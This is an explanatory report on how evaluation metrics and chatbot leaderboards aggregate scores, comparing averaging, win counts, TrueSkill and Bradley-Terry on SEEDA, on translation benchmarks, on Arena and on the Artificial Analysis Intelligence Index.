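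In meta-evaluation, researchers correlate a metric's scores for a set of systems with the human scores. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the systems, while Pearson's also depends on the gaps between their scores. If people score four systems 0, 1, 2 and 10 and a metric scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, Spearman's correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but Pearson's is 0.88.

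Aggregating a metric's scores differently from the judge's can distort its correlation with the human ranking, as the earlier example of translation systems A, B and C shows. Counting wins on the judge's scores gave the order B, A, C. Suppose a metric gave every translation the same score as the judge did. Averaging the metric's scores would produce the order A, C, B, and its Spearman correlation with the human ranking would be −0.5. If researchers counted wins for the metric too, the correlation would be 1.

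### The SEEDA benchmark

Researchers usually test metrics for grammatical error correction on SEEDA, a set of human judgements that Kobayashi and colleagues published in 2024. The texts are essays by students in Singapore. Three native English speakers each made 200 rankings of up to five corrections of a sentence. These rankings gave 5,347 pairwise judgements, which TrueSkill turned into a ranking of the systems.

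SEEDA contains two such rankings. For the sentence-level ranking, the judges ranked whole corrected sentences. For the edit-level ranking, they marked which of a system's changes were valid and which errors it had fixed. Software calculated a score for each corrected sentence from these marks, ranked the corrections by score, and passed the resulting wins and losses to TrueSkill.

Kobayashi and colleagues recommend testing metrics first on 12 sets of corrections, 11 from systems and one from human editors who changed as little as possible. A second, harder test adds corrections from GPT-3.5 and from human editors who rewrote sentences freely to make them fluent. Metrics that compare a correction with a reference often give these two added sets low scores, although judges ranked them highest.

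### Running TrueSkill on a metric's scores

Goto and colleagues used SEEDA to test whether metrics match the human ranking more closely when their scores are also aggregated with TrueSkill. An earlier study had used TrueSkill for its own GPT-4 metrics but conventional averages or pooled counts for all the others.

After turning each sentence's scores into wins and losses, Goto and colleagues counted each pair of systems from both sides, so 12 systems produce 132 comparisons per sentence. That makes 51,612 comparisons over SEEDA's 391 sentences, about ten times the number of human judgements.

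They tested seven metrics. ERRANT extracts the changes a system made and checks how many match a human reference, giving precision more weight than recall (the share of the reference's corrections the system made). PT-ERRANT also weights each change by its effect on the sentence's similarity to the reference. GLEU and GREEN count short word sequences the correction shares with the original sentence and the reference. SOME, IMPARA and Scribendi need no reference.

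The table gives Pearson correlations with the sentence-level human ranking.

| Metric | 12 systems: conventional | 12 systems: TrueSkill | With fluent rewrites: conventional | With fluent rewrites: TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 0.545 | 0.763 | −0.591 | −0.463 |
| PT-ERRANT | 0.700 | 0.870 | −0.546 | −0.366 |
| GLEU | 0.886 | 0.863 | 0.155 | 0.017 |
| GREEN | 0.925 | 0.855 | 0.185 | −0.214 |
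| SOME | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.971 |
| IMPARA | 0.916 | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.975 |
| Scribendi | 0.620 | 0.674 | 0.604 | 0.745 |

Five of the seven metrics improved in both tests. IMPARA had been well behind GPT-4 when its scores were averaged, but it now scored 0.975, above GPT-4's best result of 0.952 on the same test. The earlier mixture of procedures had made GPT-4 look better than IMPARA at judging fluent rewrites. GPT-4 still led on the 12 systems, 0.958 to 0.939.

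GLEU and GREEN got worse, and when the fluent rewrites were included, GREEN's correlation went from weakly positive to weakly negative. Goto and colleagues write that there was "no effect" on these metrics, but they then attribute the "negative effects" to people not judging sentences by short word sequences.

The results were more mixed on the edit-level human ranking. The correlations for SOME and IMPARA fell slightly on the 12 systems, for example from 0.901 to 0.893 for SOME. Across both human rankings, both sets of systems, and both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, TrueSkill raised 35 of the 56 values, lowered 20 and left one unchanged.

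### Where the gains come from

TrueSkill probably explains little of ERRANT's large gain. ERRANT's conventional score pools the counts of correct and incorrect changes over the whole test set. Goto and colleagues needed a score for each sentence to decide which system won it, so they switched to sentence-level scores as well as to TrueSkill. Kobayashi and colleagues had already tested sentence-level scoring without TrueSkill in SentERRANT, which averages the sentence scores. The table compares Pearson correlations for the three procedures, with the first two columns from Kobayashi and colleagues and the last from Goto and colleagues.

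| Human ranking | Pooled counts | Averaged sentence scores | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level, 12 systems | 0.557 | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| Edit-level, 12 systems | 0.697 | 0.860 | 0.881 |
| Edit-level, with fluent rewrites | −0.502 | −0.357 | −0.374 |

Averaging sentence scores accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The comparison is fair because Goto and colleagues' results for pooled counts are almost the same as those in the first column (0.545, 0.689 and −0.507). Counting wins may still improve the order a little, since Spearman's correlation in the first row was 0.643 with averaged scores and 0.706 with TrueSkill.

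The same two changes affected GLEU and GREEN, so their losses are not necessarily evidence against TrueSkill either. Scores based on short word sequences may be too unreliable on a single sentence. Averaging GREEN's sentence scores would separate the two explanations, but Goto and colleagues did not report that average.

SOME and IMPARA provide a cleaner test because their conventional scores are already averages over sentences. Part of their gain comes from the gaps between systems rather than their order. On the edit-level test with the fluent rewrites included, switching to TrueSkill raised IMPARA's Pearson correlation from 0.900 to 0.969 but lowered its Spearman correlation from 0.978 to 0.965. TrueSkill made the spacing between systems more like that of the human values, which also came from TrueSkill, but it made the order slightly worse, so the higher Pearson correlation doesn't help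 someone who only wants to know which system is better.

Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because with only 12 or 14 systems, a few adjacent systems swapping places can move Spearman's correlation by 0.02. Goto and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. The choice of systems matters far more. On the edit-level ranking, Kobayashi and colleagues found that ERRANT's Pearson correlation was 0.697 for the 12 systems, 0.925 when they added the uncorrected text, and −0.502 when they added the two fluent rewriters instead.

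### What a closer match can show

In the example of A, B and C, counting wins made a perfect metric correlate perfectly with the human ranking because that ranking also counted wins. If the human ranking had been an average, the same metric would have had a correlation of −0.5 when aggregated by wins and 1 when averaged, which would be a reason to average instead. Matching the procedures therefore removes an unfair penalty on the metric, but it does not show whether A or B is the better system.

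Aggregating a metric the same way as the human ranking also reproduces that ranking's faults. If counting wins hides a rare but dangerous mistranslation in the human data, a metric that counts wins will hide it too, and its correlation with the human ranking may rise as a result. To show that TrueSkill measures quality better, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on TrueSkill, such as the time editors spend repairing each system's output.

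Goto and colleagues recommend replacing averages with a rating algorithm "such as TrueSkill", so TrueSkill is only an example. Their method compares every system with every other on the same sentences, so TrueSkill has no differences between opponents to correct for. A plain win rate, as in Expected Wins, would probably give almost the same ranking. The two algorithms ranked systems very similarly even on human data, where opponents varied.

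They also recommend developing metrics that compare sentences accurately, citing as evidence that IMPARA, which learned from pairs of sentences, had higher correlations than SOME, which learned from absolute scores. The lead is small, at 0.939 against 0.932 on the 12 systems. SOME is better at picking which of two corrections a person preferred. *GEC-METRICS* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) reports that SOME matched the sentence-level human judgements for the 12 systems 77.8 per cent of the time, and IMPARA 75.3 per cent. This test needs no aggregation, so it is better evidence of how accurate the metric itself is.

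Goto and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the outputs of every system in the comparison, whereas researchers using averages can copy a rival's published score. They hope this requirement will encourage people to release reproducible systems. They also acknowledge that a TrueSkill value doesn't show why a system does well. To find out whether a system makes too many changes or too few, they recommend calculating precision and recall from the conventional pooled counts.

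### Divided practice

Researchers in grammatical error correction have not settled on one procedure. *GEC-METRICS* describes a software library of ten metrics that offers Expected Wins and TrueSkill, but the paper's main results use the conventional averages and pooled counts. The paper also combined eight metrics by averaging the rank that each gave a system, which amounts to a Borda count with the metrics as voters. The combined ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.984 with the edit-level ranking of the 12 systems, the highest in the paper. When the test included the fluent rewrites, the correlation fell to 0.803, lower than that of SOME or IMPARA alone.

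*Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses TrueSkill for every metric. The paper introduces UOT-ERRANT, which gives partial credit for a change that resembles one in the reference, whereas ERRANT requires an exact match. The researchers used TrueSkill even on GMEG-Data, a second benchmark, where people had rated corrections on continuous scales. That benchmark would be a natural place to test whether averaging works better when judges give scores. The researchers also caution that a correlation measures how well a metric ranks systems, not how well it diagnoses their weaknesses.

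Others still calculate one overall score per system and compare the resulting order with SEEDA's TrueSkill ranking. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a metric that uses a trained model to recognise valid changes missing from the references. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) did it for SURE, a metric trained on preferences between pairs of corrections but used to score one correction at a time.

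The choice affects which metric appears best. Ryu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.970 for SURE on the sentence-level ranking with the fluent rewrites, against 0.887 for IMPARA. But they used averages for IMPARA, and Goto and colleagues obtained 0.975 for IMPARA with TrueSkill. SURE might also improve with TrueSkill, so the true gap between the two is unknown. The same table includes GPT-4 results from the earlier study, which used TrueSkill. It therefore mixes the two aggregation methods, which Goto and colleagues had criticised.

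### Metrics that compare two outputs

A metric can also compare two outputs directly to determine which is better, as people do in a pairwise task. This changes how the judgments are collected, but researchers can still aggregate them by either method.

*PEAR* (2026) describes a translation metric that reads a source sentence with two translations and predicts how much better the first is than the second, with a negative number if it is worse. The researchers trained it on differences between human scores and penalised it when swapping the translations did not reverse the sign. To compare two systems, they average the predicted differences over all sentences. The human scores in their main test were averages of translators' error scores, so here too the metric is aggregated the same way as the human scores.

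To test whether comparing translations helps, they also trained versions that score one translation at a time, using the same underlying model and training data. The system-level measure in the table is higher when the metric agrees with people about which system in a pair is better, and it accounts for how certain each result is. The sentence-level measure is the share of translation pairs on which the metric agrees with people, including ties.

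| Model size | Method | System level | Sentence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million parameters | One translation at a time | 80.0 | 57.2 |
| 560 million parameters | PEAR | 80.9 | 57.9 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | One translation at a time | 80.4 | 57.6 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | PEAR | 81.5 | 58.1 |

Comparing two translations helped consistently, but by about one point. Some larger metrics that score one translation at a time still ranked systems better. With additional training data, the best reference-free version of PEAR reached 82.7 at the system level, against 84.9 for the largest reference-free MetricX-24 model and 85.4 for CometKiwi-XXL. PEAR did better than both at the sentence level.

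Predicted differences don't have to add up the way differences between scores do. If A is 2 points better than B, and B is 3 points better than C, then A should be 5 points better than C. PEAR's predictions for systems missed this sum by an average of 19 per cent of the typical difference between two systems. PEAR can also compare each system with one fixed translation, which avoids comparing every pair and gives each system a single number. Its standing among other metrics hardly changed even when the fixed translation came from a very weak system.

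Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, instead count wins. A language model compares two translations separately for faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style, and the translation that wins more of the three comparisons wins overall. If the two are level, faithfulness decides, then fluency, then style. To rank systems, the researchers use a pooled win rate in which a tie counts as half a win:

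score = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / all comparisons

The formula Gao and colleagues use keeps the ties that Expected Wins discards. They call the result a normalised Copeland score, but the formula counts individual comparisons, whereas Copeland's voting rule counts how many rivals a candidate beats. Because the score pools all of a system's comparisons into one ratio, it depends on which opponents the system meets most often. Gao and colleagues sampled fewer pairs involving the weakest of their six systems, but this should matter little to the order of the other five if all of them met it about equally often.

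They tested FiRE on English–Chinese and Russian–Chinese translations that three people had compared, using only pairs where the majority preferred one translation. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method agreed with the majority.

| Method | English–Chinese | Russian–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-XXL, scoring each translation | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| GEMBA-MQM, counting errors in each translation | 41.5 | 37.6 |
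| DeepSeek-R1, asked directly which is better | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| FiRE with DeepSeek-R1, three criteria | 65.3 | 70.1 |

FiRE was the most accurate in both languages, but for Russian–Chinese, asking the same model which translation was better did no better than MetricX. Much of FiRE's advantage there came from splitting the question into three. Methods that count errors may have done poorly partly because of ties. The test excluded pairs that people had called equal, so a method that finds no error in either translation is always marked wrong. GEMBA-MQM agreed with people on style in only 3 per cent of the English–Chinese pairs, probably because it declared most of them equal.

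FiRE did not always beat metrics that score one translation at a time. On pairs that Gao and colleagues built from translators' error annotations, it beat the best of these metrics for Hebrew–English (69.6 per cent against 69.0) and Japanese–Chinese (72.4 against 68.2). For English–German, three of them beat FiRE, the best with 67.9 per cent against its 66.3.

Comparing two outputs also introduces an order bias that separate scores avoid. When Gao and colleagues swapped the order of the translations, about a third of the judgements on each criterion for English–Chinese changed, averaged over seven language models. The overall verdicts were more stable, and FiRE's agreement with people was nearly the same in both orders (65.3 and 65.9 per cent with DeepSeek-R1). Presenting the translations in random order would stop this bias from favouring any one system.

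A judge's preference for its own family of models is harder to remove, because it helps the same system in every comparison and neither averages nor win rates can correct it. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both favoured translations by slightly earlier versions of themselves more often than people did. Gao and colleagues ranked six translation systems with DeepSeek-R1, whose developer had made none of them, and it put GPT-4o first.

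## Which procedure do public chatbot leaderboards use?

Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for chatbots, ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all its votes at once, not by using Expected Wins or TrueSkill. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later became a company, first called LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models from 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

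### How a vote becomes a score

On Arena, anyone can type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the better one or call a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear after the vote, and votes cast once the names are visible don't count. Since visitors write their own prompts, most prompts get answers from only two models, whereas in a WMT contest every system translates the same sentences.

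Arena's software usually gives every public model the same chance of appearing. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows adjustments to protect the leaderboard's integrity and the visitors' experience. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20 per cent of battles must be between two such models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking.

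A tie counts as half a win for each model. Arena also publishes a ranking that leaves ties out, as Expected Wins does. This removes about a quarter of the votes and spreads the scores out. In mid-November the gap between first and eighth place was 25 points with ties and 31 without. The top eight models kept their places, and one Anthropic model rose from eleventh to ninth. Leaving ties out may be the better choice, because *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* reports that it improved predictions of battle outcomes by 1 to 3 per cent under several rating systems. The gain is small, but it goes against the argument by Sakaguchi and colleagues that ties should affect a ranking.

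### Elo and the batch fit

Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, the system best known from chess. Each player has a rating R, and player 1's expected result against player 2 is

E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

After the match, player 1's rating changes by K × (S₁ − E₁), where S₁ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one match can change a rating. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, start every rating at 1500 and set K to 32. If two new players meet, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. If the loser wins the rematch, that player finishes about 3 points ahead, so Elo ratings, like TrueSkill's, depend on the order of matches.

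Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a rating that changes after every vote never settles on a final value. This suits chess players, whose old results become less relevant as they improve. But if a language model stays the same, its first thousand votes are as informative as its last. Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. Haak and Schaer later simulated contests among 1,000 texts with a known true order, and Bradley-Terry came closer to that order than Elo in every set-up.

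Fitting Bradley-Terry in a batch means finding the strengths that make all the observed results together as probable as possible. One method, which Haak and Schaer use, starts with equal strengths and repeats this update for every system i:

new π_i = wins of i / Σ [matches between i and j / (π_i + π_j)]

The sum runs over every opponent j, and after each round the strengths are rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example of three translation systems, the first round gives strengths of 0.47 for B, 0.33 for A and 0.20 for C. The second gives 0.51, 0.32 and 0.18, and further rounds converge to the earlier values of 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. Every round uses all the matches, so their order doesn't affect the result. Arena's software finds the strengths by logistic regression, which maximises the same probability.

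Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which B would be about 100 points ahead of A. On 22 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second model and 34 more than the fifteenth. If a tie counts as half a win, it should therefore win about 51 per cent of its comparisons with the second model and 55 per cent of those with the fifteenth.

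### Intervals and rank spreads

Until July 2025, Arena measured the uncertainty of its scores with the bootstrap, as Koehn did for WMT. It then switched to a formula that gives almost the same intervals with far less computing, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In Arena's mid-November ranking, the top model scored 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes, and a model with 84,375 votes had an interval of ± 3.

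Each model also has a *rank spread*, its best and worst possible ranks given all the intervals. Arena defines the best rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's, and the worst rank as one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above this model's lower end. The top model's interval ran from 1516 to 1536. No other interval lay wholly above it, and two reached above 1516, so its rank spread was 1–3.

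Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is too generous. The fourth model, at 1507 ± 6, had a rank spread of 3–10, so it counted as tied with the first, although its score interval ended at 1513 and the first model's began at 1516.

### Why not Expected Wins or TrueSkill?

The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard form 90,951 pairs, and many of these pairs were never compared directly because Arena retires old models. Bradley-Terry can still rank the models without those comparisons, but Expected Wins can't.

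TrueSkill can handle them too, but its ratings depend on the order of the votes, and it has no built-in way to correct for features of the answers, such as length. Bradley-Terry can include such features in its regression, which is one reason Arena gives for choosing it.

TrueSkill is still used where models compete without human voters, as in the SKATE tournament and the debate benchmark described earlier. Pax Historia's *Pax Arena Methodology* describes a smaller leaderboard that, like Arena, fits a Bradley-Terry model to human votes. The votes come from blind comparisons by players of a history game.

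### Some models get more votes than others

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, found that a few developers had much more access to Arena's data than others. It estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent. The researchers had a stake in the question. According to a passage quoted by Willison, they began investigating after submitting their own open-weight model, Aya Expanse, and noticing that it appeared less often than proprietary models.

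LMArena replied that it deliberately showed new models more often, to collect data quickly, and top-voted models more often, to give visitors good answers. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still gave these as examples of adjustments, but the current version does not.

Unequal sampling can change the order of models when their results don't fit Bradley-Terry exactly. If they did, it would only make some scores less precise. In the earlier cycle of F, G and H, every pair was compared equally often, so Bradley-Terry gave all three the same score. If F and G are compared 30 times and the other pairs only three times each, still with results of two to one, F scores about 50 points above H, although H beat F, and G comes last.

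Since July 2025 Arena has corrected for this by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often that kind of battle appears. In the example, a battle between F and G would count a tenth as much as the others, and the three models would be level again. The reweighting widens the intervals and so produces more ties. Arena states that its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling, but reweighting can't supply results for pairs that never met, so their ranking still depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

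Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) fitted rating systems to part of the votes and tested how well they predicted the rest, much as Hopkins and May had proposed for translation. They report that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, gave the most consistent results. The report appeared in the same month as Arena's reweighting, so the researchers probably tested Bradley-Terry without it.

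### Testing many versions and publishing the best

The same audit found that a small group of developers could test many versions of a model privately and release only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the version with the highest score selects for luck, even if all the versions are equally good. The interval of ± 10 from 4,273 votes suggests about ± 21 from 1,000 votes, or a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest score among ten equally good versions would then be about 16 points too high on average. On the November leaderboard, 16 extra points would lift the twelfth model to third.

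In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state in its policy that every developer may test several versions, and argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive after release. The bias does shrink, but if the test votes stay in the fit, a bias of 16 points from 1,000 votes is still about 4 points after 3,000 new ones. LMArena first planned to mark a score only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

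Arena also shares the conversations from private testing with developers to help them improve their models. Developers can learn from these conversations what kind of answer voters like, even if, as LMArena replied, models can't memorise a test made of visitors' own prompts.

The version of a model that people vote on may also differ from the one released to the public. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena. Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to Arena and changed its policy.

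The two versions ranked very differently. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's introduction to its open-source ranking software, fits a plain Bradley-Terry model to votes the company released in July 2025. In that fit, the experimental version came ninth, 6 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November 2026 the public version was 260th, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 161st. Part of this difference may come from the correction for style, which the *Arena-Rank* fit did not apply.

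### Close scores and a few votes

When scores are this close, a few votes can decide the order. In mid-November the first model led the second by 4 points, which near the top of the scale is about half a percentage point in a model's average result. The leader would have lost its lead if about 25 of its 4,273 votes had been losses instead of wins. This rough calculation ignores the reweighting, but it suggests that a small number of careless or dishonest votes could change which model is first. The rank spread accounts only for random variation, so it doesn't protect against biased votes.

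Arena filters its votes instead. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, which account for less than 4 per cent of votes. Finally, it limits how many votes come from the most frequently repeated prompts, which discards around 10 per cent of votes.

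### Long answers and bold type

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form,

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + g · (style of A − style of B))

where σ is the logistic curve, s is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, and g is the effect of style, which the regression estimates from the votes. The published strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. On the leaderboard for hard prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with a version of ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

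The correction assumes that style has the same effect on average whatever the question, and that it isn't part of what makes an answer good. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, and the regression can't separate this from a preference for length. Arena found that style affects votes differently on search questions, and in August 2025 it made the uncorrected fit the default for its search leaderboard.

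The ranking model can include other biases in the same way. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10 per cent of ordinary chat sessions into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and chatbots had an advantage if they came from the same company as the one that gave the earlier answers. In May Arena added a term for each bias to the ranking model.

Since July 2026, Arena has also offered AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models instead of new votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, these reward models learned to predict what people prefer from millions of past votes.

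### A leaderboard that averages scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most tasks have either a pass-or-fail test or a correct answer to match. The average can hide large differences between categories. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

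Even this average includes an evaluation based on pairwise comparisons, AA-Briefcase, which has 15 per cent of the weight and asks models to complete projects such as market research. Language models compare the results in pairs, and a version of Bradley-Terry that accounts for each judge's reliability turns the comparisons into an Elo-style rating. The Index subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score, so a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the Index.

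Artificial Analysis fixes this rating when it adds a model, so later entrants can't change the model's Index score. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), Arena made a similar change in November 2026 to its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). It now measures those scores relative to a set of established models, so a score doesn't fall just because the average entrant improves.

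The two leaderboards order the same models quite differently. The table shows the six leading models on version 4.3 of the Index, which Artificial Analysis published in September 2026, and their places in Arena's text ranking of 22 November.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Arena score | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 1,502 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 1,493 or lower | below 15 |
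| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 1,493 or lower | below 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 1,504 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | 1,498 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 1,493 or lower | below 15 |

GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Index, but in mid-November the highest-ranked OpenAI model on Arena was 23rd. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, was second on the Index, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in November, but it was not in Arena's top 15 three days after joining the text leaderboard. Of Google's two newest models, Gemini 4 Neon was slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on the Index but 15 points behind it on Arena, although Neon had been released only days earlier and its Arena score was still uncertain.

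These differences can't be attributed to aggregation alone, because the leaderboards also differ in tasks and judges. Arena's voters ask everyday questions and choose the answer they prefer, while the Index tests whether a model can repair software or solve research problems. Some models' settings also differ, and the dates are two months apart.

Aggregation is probably not the main cause. At least half of the current Index's weight comes from tasks that a model either passes or fails. As shown earlier, counting wins on such a test, with a tie as half a win, ranks models in the same order as averaging their scores, so the two leaderboards would still measure different things if the Index switched to counting wins.
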